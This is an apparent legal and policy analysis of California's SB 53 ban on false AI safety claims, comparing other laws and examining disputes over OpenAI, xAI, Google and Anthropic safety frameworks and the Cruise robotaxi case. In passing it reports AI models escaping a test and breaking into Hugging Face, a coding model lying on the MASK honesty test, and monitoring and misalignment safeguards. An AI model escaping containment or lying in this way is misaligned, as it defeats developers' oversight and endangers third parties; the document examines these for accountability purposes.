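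The last column can decide a case. Suppose the laboratory promises in its framework that a person will "monitor" each test run, and its staff reasonably believe that watching a recording on Monday is enough. If a court decides that "monitor" means watching live, the laboratory has broken its framework, even if it was sincere. Its announcement that it had followed the framework was also false, but the exception may protect that statement.

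The ban on false statements (section 22757.12(e)) covers remarks in interviews and reports to state officials as well as published documents. It applies only to statements about catastrophic risk, so it does not cover a false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers. It probably covers a false claim that a person watches every test run, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. The laboratory could respond that its tests never risked 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

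SB 53 doesn't specify to whom a false statement must matter. In securities law, it must matter to investors, and under the False Claims Act, to the agency that pays. In its findings, the legislature mentions public trust and informing the government, which suggests a wider audience. If a court applied the securities law test, a developer could argue that a danger to third parties was immaterial to investors.

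The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. The Attorney General might still use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

### Honest mistakes and redactions

The exception protects a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions.

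If a communications officer checks the weekend roster before publishing the laboratory's sentence, and the roster wrongly lists someone as on duty, the exception should apply. If she instead copies the sentence from a two-year-old page without asking anyone, she may be sincere, but a court could easily find her unreasonable. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would probably lose in the second case, because carelessness isn't scienter. SB 53 is stricter and works more like a negligence rule for statements.

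The text doesn't specify who must prove good faith. California courts usually put that burden on the party claiming an exception, so the laboratory would want a record of who checked the statement and how. Few other parts of the law give it a reason to keep records.

Lawmakers added the exception to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Dropping the audits may matter most, because an auditor could have found the empty desk before an accident.

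SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law has no similar retention rule for test logs or staff rosters, so a laboratory could keep a redacted paragraph about monitoring for five years but delete the roster that would disprove it.

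A redaction can also create a half-truth. The statement "Our tests found no sign that the model conceals its objectives" would mislead readers if the developer had blacked out the rest of the sentence, "but most of the tests failed to run".

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. Employees can report violations to him but, unlike under the False Claims Act, they get no share of the money. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude whoever draws up the roster. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that person.

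### A million dollars against a developer's revenue

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which takes in that much every 17 or 18 hours. Alphabet had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million about every 80 seconds.

In the earlier example of the $40 million safeguard, a fine had to exceed $30 million to make lying unprofitable, even with harm liability in place. The Attorney General would have to prove more than 30 violations to exceed that amount. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. The same false sentence on a website, in a system card and in a report to the state could count as one violation or three.

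The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations at 30%. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

### New York, Connecticut and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act is mostly a disclosure law, like California's.

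Under New York's law, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. Pao and colleagues note that the law explicitly forbids materially false or misleading statements in these submissions. Developers will know less about an incident after three days than after two weeks, so honest errors are more likely.

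Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues warn that investors could use the summaries to show that executives knew a public statement was false. SB 53 has a similar provision. Under either law, a chief executive would struggle to deny knowing about a problem that an employee had reported through the company's own channel.

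A bill introduced in the Utah Legislature contained a similar ban on false statements about risk.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Its penalties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2026.

| Law | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A missing document or incident report, a breach of the developer's framework, a false statement | $1 million per violation |
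| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Missing reports, false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | A general-purpose model provider's breach of its duties, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

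For a provider with Alphabet's revenue, 3% would be about $12 billion, or 12,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it may well fine far less than the maximum.

The EU provisions on false information apply to answers that authorities have requested, so a false sentence on a laboratory's website doesn't violate them by itself. But the Commission can ask who was monitoring a system on a particular day, and replying "we maintain strong human oversight" would be risky, because an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. In California, developers mostly choose their own wording, so they can more easily comply by being vague.

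The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. A provider that fails to do so can be fined even if everything it said was true.

### Consumer protection law

A state can sue over a deceptive AI safety claim without an AI statute. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025). State attorneys general can typically seek injunctions, civil penalties and restitution. Consumers can usually sue under the state laws too, but not under the federal act. The state laws vary in strength, and some exempt whole industries.

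Under the federal act, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, although it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks a later order. State penalties can grow much larger, because courts may count every misleading communication separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, but there were roughly 240,000 violations. A developer could therefore face larger penalties under an old consumer law with a small maximum per violation than under SB 53.

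How far these laws apply to AI is disputed. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

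ICLE, a law and economics research center, agrees that the FTC can punish concrete false claims in advertising. It doubts that the agency can treat a chatbot's inaccurate answers as deception when the developer has warned users about errors. OpenAI, for example, tells users that "accuracy will never reach 100%". ICLE also suggests that Grok's description of itself as "truth-seeking" may be puffery.

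Those arguments would do little to help the laboratory with the empty desk, because a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't qualify a statement about who watches test runs. The laboratory could better argue that the statement wasn't material to customers, or that it was part of a public debate about AI and wasn't advertising.

Nike made a version of the second argument when an activist sued it under California's consumer laws, alleging that its press releases and letters defending its overseas factories made false claims about working conditions. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. A developer that describes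 its own safety practices should expect the same treatment, at least in California.

### Preemption and the bills in Congress

Federal law can override (preempt) state law, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of late November 2026, federal law had not preempted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the administration's main attempts at preemption over the past year were an executive order, a legislative framework and the FTC's proposed statement, none of which is a statute.

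The executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the law in May before any court ruled.

Under the FTC's theory, a state law conflicts with Section 5 if it makes an AI company deceive its customers. ICLE finds this unconvincing, even though it favors a national framework. It knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from complying with Section 5, and courts have long let state consumer laws operate alongside the FTC Act. The theory fits SB 53 especially badly, because a duty to publish accurate information about risks doesn't require anyone to deceive a customer.

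Congress could preempt SB 53 more securely. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Generally applicable laws, which should include most tort and consumer protection law, would survive.

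The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would mainly regulate conduct. Large developers would have to follow a published framework that met federal minimum standards, and hire an auditor each year to check that they did. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Experts could easily disagree on that standard.

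The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A 60-day breach could cost $60 million, enough to change the developer's choice in the earlier illustration. Developers that defied an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model could pay $10 million a day.

The sponsors' summary of the bill mentions a ban on material misrepresentations only for reports and opinions in the outside verification process. If Congress passed the bill in that form, California might lose its specific ban on false safety claims and have to rely on its consumer laws. Developers who made false claims would be easier to catch, though, because an auditor would have looked at the roster.

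Trahan proposed a different approach on November 19, "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Courts would then have to decide whether SB 53's ban on false statements is more protective than an audit.

The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention any new right to compensation for people injured by an AI system, so state tort law would still mostly govern liability for harm.

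Quick passage looks unlikely. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which probably improves the prospects of floor preemption, although President Trump could veto a bill.

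### Whether the ban discourages warnings

SB 53 may give developers a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Its ban on false statements covers alarming statements as well as reassuring ones, and an executive can avoid violating it by saying nothing about the risk.

The good-faith exception addresses much of this. An executive who sincerely says that her company's models could cause a disaster, and has sensible reasons for thinking so, doesn't break the law if she turns out to be wrong. Large developers also can't stay silent altogether, because they have a duty to publish.

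That second reply is weaker than it seems. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a developer can fill many of the required headings with general language. The duty to publish also doesn't cover interviews, blog posts or conference talks, where employees often speak more frankly, so a cautious lawyer could still tell them to avoid the subject there.

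But a company can earn back the fine in a few minutes or hours, so the fine gives it little reason to silence its chief executive and does little to deter lying. Investor suits probably have more influence. The reports that SB 53 requires can become evidence in those suits, and SB 53's exception doesn't apply there.

### The First Amendment

SB 53 both compels and punishes speech, and each raises a constitutional question. No court appears to have decided either question for this law, but a challenge to another California statute gives some indication of how courts might rule.

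California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak and would expose its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. As Pao and colleagues point out, the ruling doesn't settle the merits, and xAI appealed.

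The reasoning should help California defend the more factual parts of SB 53's model reports, such as restrictions on use and the involvement of outside evaluators. The framework is more vulnerable because it must explain how a developer approaches risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with the social network X against a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court thought the law forced them to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that the thresholds at which it considers a model catastrophically dangerous are also such opinions. California could reply that SB 53 asks for safety procedures, which the company needs anyway, and lets the company choose them.

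ICLE objects to the ban on false statements on constitutional grounds. It cites *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and a plurality rejected the idea that false statements have no constitutional protection. ICLE argues that, outside advertising, a rule against false speech as such would have to meet the strictest constitutional test. It adds that proving fraud requires more than showing that a statement was false, and that the government must bear the full burden of proof.

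SB 53 requires that a false statement be material and excuses reasonable mistakes, which brings it closer to a fraud law. But it doesn't require that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, and the developer may have to prove its own good faith. The state would find the ban hardest to defend if it were applied to an executive who carelessly misstated a fact in a newspaper essay about the future of AI. A knowingly false sentence about weekend supervision, published to help sell the model, would be a much easier case.

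## Testing whether an AI safety claim can be proved false

A ban on false statements has no effect on a claim that no evidence could contradict. A reader can ask seven questions about a safety claim before relying on it or bringing a case over it.

1. What is the exact sentence, and which document is it in? News stories often drop the qualifying words. The document matters because SB 53 makes a developer follow its framework, but not every blog post.
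2. Which models and activities does it cover?
3. What amount or event separates true from false?
4. How would someone measure that? A named test that outsiders can run is better than the company's judgment.
5. Who holds the evidence, and could a plaintiff or regulator get it?
6. By what date must the sentence be true?
7. Who may reinterpret or amend it, and would the change apply to the past?

The laboratory's claim that "a person watches every test run" does well on most of these questions. But the laboratory holds the roster and the logs, and its lawyers could argue about whether a ten-minute trial is a "test run".

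### Scoring two sentences

A grader can give each of the last six answers 2 points if the text settles the matter, 1 if it partly does, and 0 if the answer depends entirely on the developer's judgment. OpenAI made the two promises below in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The first is that changes to the framework, and the reasons for them, will be "documented in a changelog and published within 30 days of the update". The second is that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" to bring risks down to "acceptable levels".

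| Question | Publish changes within 30 days | Apply "appropriate" mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1: covers "material" updates, an undefined term | 1: covers models OpenAI releases, and "in some cases" those it uses internally |
| Threshold | 2: 30 days | 0: "appropriate" and "acceptable" have no fixed meaning |
| Method | 2: compare two dates | 0: a "holistic judgment" |
| Evidence | 1: the publication date is public, but only OpenAI knows when it made the change | 1: OpenAI writes down its reasons but holds the records |
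| Date | 2: 30 days after the update | 1: before release, but unclear for internal use |
| Amendment | 2: SB 53 sets the same deadline, so OpenAI can't remove it | 0: OpenAI decides what is appropriate |
| Total out of 12 | 10 | 3 |

Another grader might score either sentence a point or two differently, but is unlikely to differ by seven. The total does not measure the chance of winning in court, because a zero for the threshold can defeat a case whatever the other scores are.

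All the fixed time limits in OpenAI's framework concern documents: 30 days for publishing changes, six months for deciding whether to update a report on a model, and 12 months for reviewing the framework. When OpenAI describes what it will do about danger, it tends to use the word "appropriate", which appears more than a dozen times in 20 pages.

Precise promises about safety are possible, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error stage of training) and all evaluations involving tool use, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. This is close to the laboratory's sentence, with software in place of a person. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. But OpenAI announced only a requirement,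 so an unmonitored run would show that someone had broken the rule without making the announcement false. The same run would prove the sentence "we monitor every run" false.

### Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its older safety framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards this framework required against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions.

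The disputed words are in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the risk at each level in one column and lists the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include ones against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. But in the risk column, OpenAI warns that models could get around its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

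In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that this model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson added that proxy tests and internal experts supported that conclusion, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

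The critics have the better reading. Elsewhere in the same framework, OpenAI calls for a misalignment report on any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity line meant the same thing, it would add very little, and courts usually prefer a reading that leaves no line redundant. But OpenAI's interpretation isn't absurd, because the only risk in that row that clearly involves a misaligned model is the one described together with autonomy.

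Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its claim is hard to test because the company admitted that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. The evidence it did have was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", but it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test run by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out, yet it assumed the model fell short on autonomy, which it couldn't properly measure.

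The last question, who may reinterpret the text, matters most here. The framework gives an internal Safety Advisory Group the final say on whether a model is covered, but not on what a safeguard requirement means. SB 53 allows OpenAI to amend the framework, but OpenAI instead said what the text had always meant. That interpretation would excuse past as well as future conduct, but a court wouldn't have to accept it.

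If California sued for breach of the framework, OpenAI's sincerity would be no defense, so the case would depend on what the framework's words mean. California would also have to show that the *Preparedness Framework* was the document SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow in February, before the company published a separate one for that purpose. If the state sued over a false statement instead, what employees had understood would matter, as it did in *SuperValu*. A 2025 planning memo that tied the safeguards to autonomy would help OpenAI a great deal.

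The system card's introduction also contains a sentence that might mislead, in which OpenAI describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the card, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. Because the card includes this admission, a claim of deception would be fairly weak. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

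### When a model becomes "Critical"

The higher level in the *Preparedness Framework* is "Critical". OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Critics argued that the models had crossed the "Critical" threshold.

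A model can be Critical in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading covered the July models, but he also pointed out a loophole. The flaws they exploited might not have included the most severe kind, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*

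That loophole affects only the first way. The second doesn't mention severity, so OpenAI would have to argue that the attack wasn't novel or that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target. Neither term has a definition that an outsider could apply. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the threshold but promised a technical report. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical.

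The same announcement was about a newer model, Astra, which had not been involved in the intrusion. What OpenAI did over the next month tested the promise to halt.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules |
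| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller ones continued |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on three things that the 2025 text leaves open. The duty to halt might have begun on August 7, when the company couldn't rule out the danger, or only when it reached a firm conclusion. "Further development" might or might not include small training runs. OpenAI also hadn't yet defined the Critical standard that its safeguards had to meet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such safeguards must both stop malicious users and contain a model that acts without authorization. OpenAI could argue that it had specified its standard before restarting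 the large run, but a critic could reply that the company wrote the standard and passed it within a month.

The promise to halt scores perhaps 2 on the 12-point scale, but OpenAI did delay training, at what it called great cost. A promise that is almost impossible to enforce can still affect what a company does, perhaps because employees and journalists take it seriously.

In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still planning the rewrite in mid-August. Failing to meet that expectation doesn't make the statement false. A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI didn't really expect to make the update in time when it wrote the statement.

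### Astra's unpublished risk assessments

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its newer framework, written for SB 53. That framework has four categories of risk, including loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers of danger. OpenAI had not published a tier for any of its three releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" in its compliance. The company added that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

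The wording of OpenAI's promise about the tiers helps the company. It promised to use them "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it didn't explicitly promise to publish a tier. For cyberattacks the omission hardly matters, because the definition of Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. Anyone who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can work out the tier.

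OpenAI's claim about loss of control is harder to defend. In the framework, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. If it made no such estimate for Astra, the statement was false for that model, and if it did make one, it owed the public some details. The Midas Project argues that the older framework, which OpenAI did apply to Astra, has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI could answer that it assesses self-improvement under the older framework, that the newer one treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control, and that "details" can be brief. But the state could settle most of this by asking to see the estimate, so this complaint is more promising than the one about missing tiers.

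### A clear number and an unclear trigger

A threshold can be exact and still fail because of its scope. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework committing it not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own than in one that chats.

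As Gallagher describes it, the limit would score about 9 out of 12, with full marks for its threshold, method, evidence and date. It loses points because xAI could decide after the fact which models the limit covered. Naming the exempt models in advance would have taken xAI one line. The release came before SB 53 took effect, so California couldn't penalize xAI for it under that law, but the same dispute today could lead to a claim for breach.

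xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. That kept to the limit, but a result so close to it deserves a second look. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score by about three points in either direction. A framework with a numerical limit should therefore specify how many times the company runs the test and which result counts.

Google's dispute was over when an update requires new tests. On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini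 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google added that it had run additional evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

The increase in performance would be hard to dismiss as immaterial, although skill at abstract puzzles isn't a dangerous capability in itself. Google's second reply may be a good answer to the charge that it broke its framework, if it committed to running evaluations but not to publishing them. The first reply is legally riskier because Google's server records would show which model answered users' questions on February 12. If it was not Gemini 3 Pro, the spokesperson made a false statement, though SB 53's good-faith exception might protect it. California would still have to show that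 the statement concerned catastrophic risk and was material.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would make all developers explain how they assess and reduce risk. The company already had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a specified capability. But shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. In February, version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped the commitment to pause. The table follows the account of Gallagher, a critic.

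| | Responsible Scaling Policy before February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Anthropic's framework under SB 53 |
| If a model reaches a danger level | Specified safeguards, or a pause | No commitment to pause | Risk tiers, but no binding mitigations |
| What would show a breach | Carrying on without the safeguards | Carrying on would no longer be enough | Very little, since a tier requires no particular action |

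Dividing its promises this way protects Anthropic much better against claims for breach than against claims for false statements. California can penalize the company for departing from the compliance framework, but probably not for departing from the voluntary policy. But if Anthropic falsely announced "we applied every safeguard in our Responsible Scaling Policy", the statement would violate SB 53, and investors could also sue over it now that Anthropic is a listed company.

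Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, says the company gave up its binding commitments because that policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The pressure arose because crossing a threshold could have forced a slowdown that was ruinous for business while competitors kept building. Karnofsky, who is judging his own company, doesn't believe it made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

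His account identifies a weakness that applying the seven questions would also have revealed. The commitment was harder to check than it looked, because although a pause is easy to observe, Anthropic decided whether a model had reached the threshold, and a finding that it hadn't would avoid the pause. Pressure on this kind of judgment increases with how much a company would lose from the consequence it triggers.

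Fear of liability is a good explanation for the compliance framework. Anthropic wrote it for SB 53 and published it just before the law took effect. The law has no good-faith exception for a company that breaks its framework, so a careful lawyer would advise promising little in one. The fine is too small to have been frightening, but a finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules would have been more damaging, especially in an investor's lawsuit.

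Competition explains the end of the pause commitment better than liability does, because Anthropic had already kept that commitment out of its legal document. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced returns. SB 53 became law more than a year later, so their argument didn't depend on it.

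Scientific uncertainty probably made the competitive pressure worse. If a test could clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, companies would have little room for wishful thinking. OpenAI had the same difficulty measuring autonomy. A company that doesn't know which safeguards a future model will need also has an honest reason not to promise particular ones. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set the best standards. But uncertainty can't explain why Anthropic promised less in one document than in the other, since it knew equally little when it wrote both.

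### What OpenAI left out of its legal framework

OpenAI has made a similar division. In its announcement, it describes the newer framework as applying relevant parts of its approach to "specific regulatory obligations". Comparing the two texts shows what OpenAI left out and what it added.

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* (voluntary) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (for SB 53 and EU rules) |
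|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous cyber capability | "Critical" | Tier 3, with almost the same definition |
| What follows | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels; no mention of halting development |
| High cyber capability, used internally on a large scale | Safeguards against misalignment | "Appropriate" mitigations |
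| A competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own, but must admit it publicly and stay more protective than the competitor | No such provision |
| Loss of control | Several separate topics, mostly for research | A category of its own, with three largely "exploratory" tiers |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other policies | A category of its own, also exploratory |

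The legal document is broader, but the promises that led to the February and July disputes are only in the voluntary one. California might still argue that OpenAI must keep them, because OpenAI wrote in the newer framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would point to another passage, where it explains that the voluntary framework covers practices beyond legal requirements. The answer would also matter outside the state, since Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

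The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts helped guide, counted 12 companies that published or updated one of these frameworks in 2025. According to Gallagher, the report found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

Anyone who grades frameworks should give separate scores for how much a promise would protect people and how easily someone could prove it broken. OpenAI's promise to publish changes within 30 days scores 10 out of 12 for falsifiability, but keeping it would not stop an agent from escaping. Gallagher likewise argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little.

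## Cases that use both grounds for the same events

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists and several regulators about the stop but left out the dragging.

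Six proceedings followed, some over the dragging, some over the incomplete account and one over both.

| Proceeding | Trigger | Time after the crash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's motor vehicle department | Unsafe driving and withheld footage | 22 days | Cruise had to stop its commercial service in the state |
| The pedestrian's claim | Her injuries | At most 7 months | Settlement of $8 million to $12 million |
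| California's utilities regulator | Information withheld for 15 days | About 9 months | $112,500 |
| Federal road safety regulator | Incomplete crash reports | Almost 12 months | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal criminal charge | A false report | 13 months | $500,000 and a three-year agreement that defers prosecution |
| GM investors' class action | Statements about the technology and the crash | Unresolved after 32 months | Nothing yet |

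The settlement figure comes from an unnamed source cited in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024), and the date of the deal is unclear. The three penalties for withholding information total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the lowest settlement estimate.

Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than any of these payments did. Within six months of the crash, GM had cut the company's annual budget by $1 billion and replaced nearly all of its managers, according to Mathews. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

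It is hard to tell how much of that damage came from the accident and how much from hiding it. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives both as reasons for the suspension. The department found that the cars were not safe for the public, because the second maneuver had put the pedestrian at risk of further injury, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. At a meeting on October 3, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the second maneuver from another government agency and received the full footage ten days after the meeting.

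If Cruise had been candid, it would have avoided the second finding but not the first, so it might still have lost its permit, perhaps sooner. That gave it a motive to stay quiet that a fine of $112,500 could hardly outweigh.

### The question on the crash report form

The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had the full video from the first day, but Cruise still got into trouble for its written reports. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, companies that run driverless cars must report a serious crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day. The form calls for a description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In both reports, Cruise described the crash only up to the first stop, and it did not add the dragging until November 3.

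The omission was much easier to prove on this form than it would have been on a website, because NHTSA had explicitly asked what happened after the crash. The same description on a website might have been a half-truth, and lawyers could have argued about what readers would assume. Cruise also could not use the video as an excuse. It admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors did not have to show that the report had made anyone's injuries worse.

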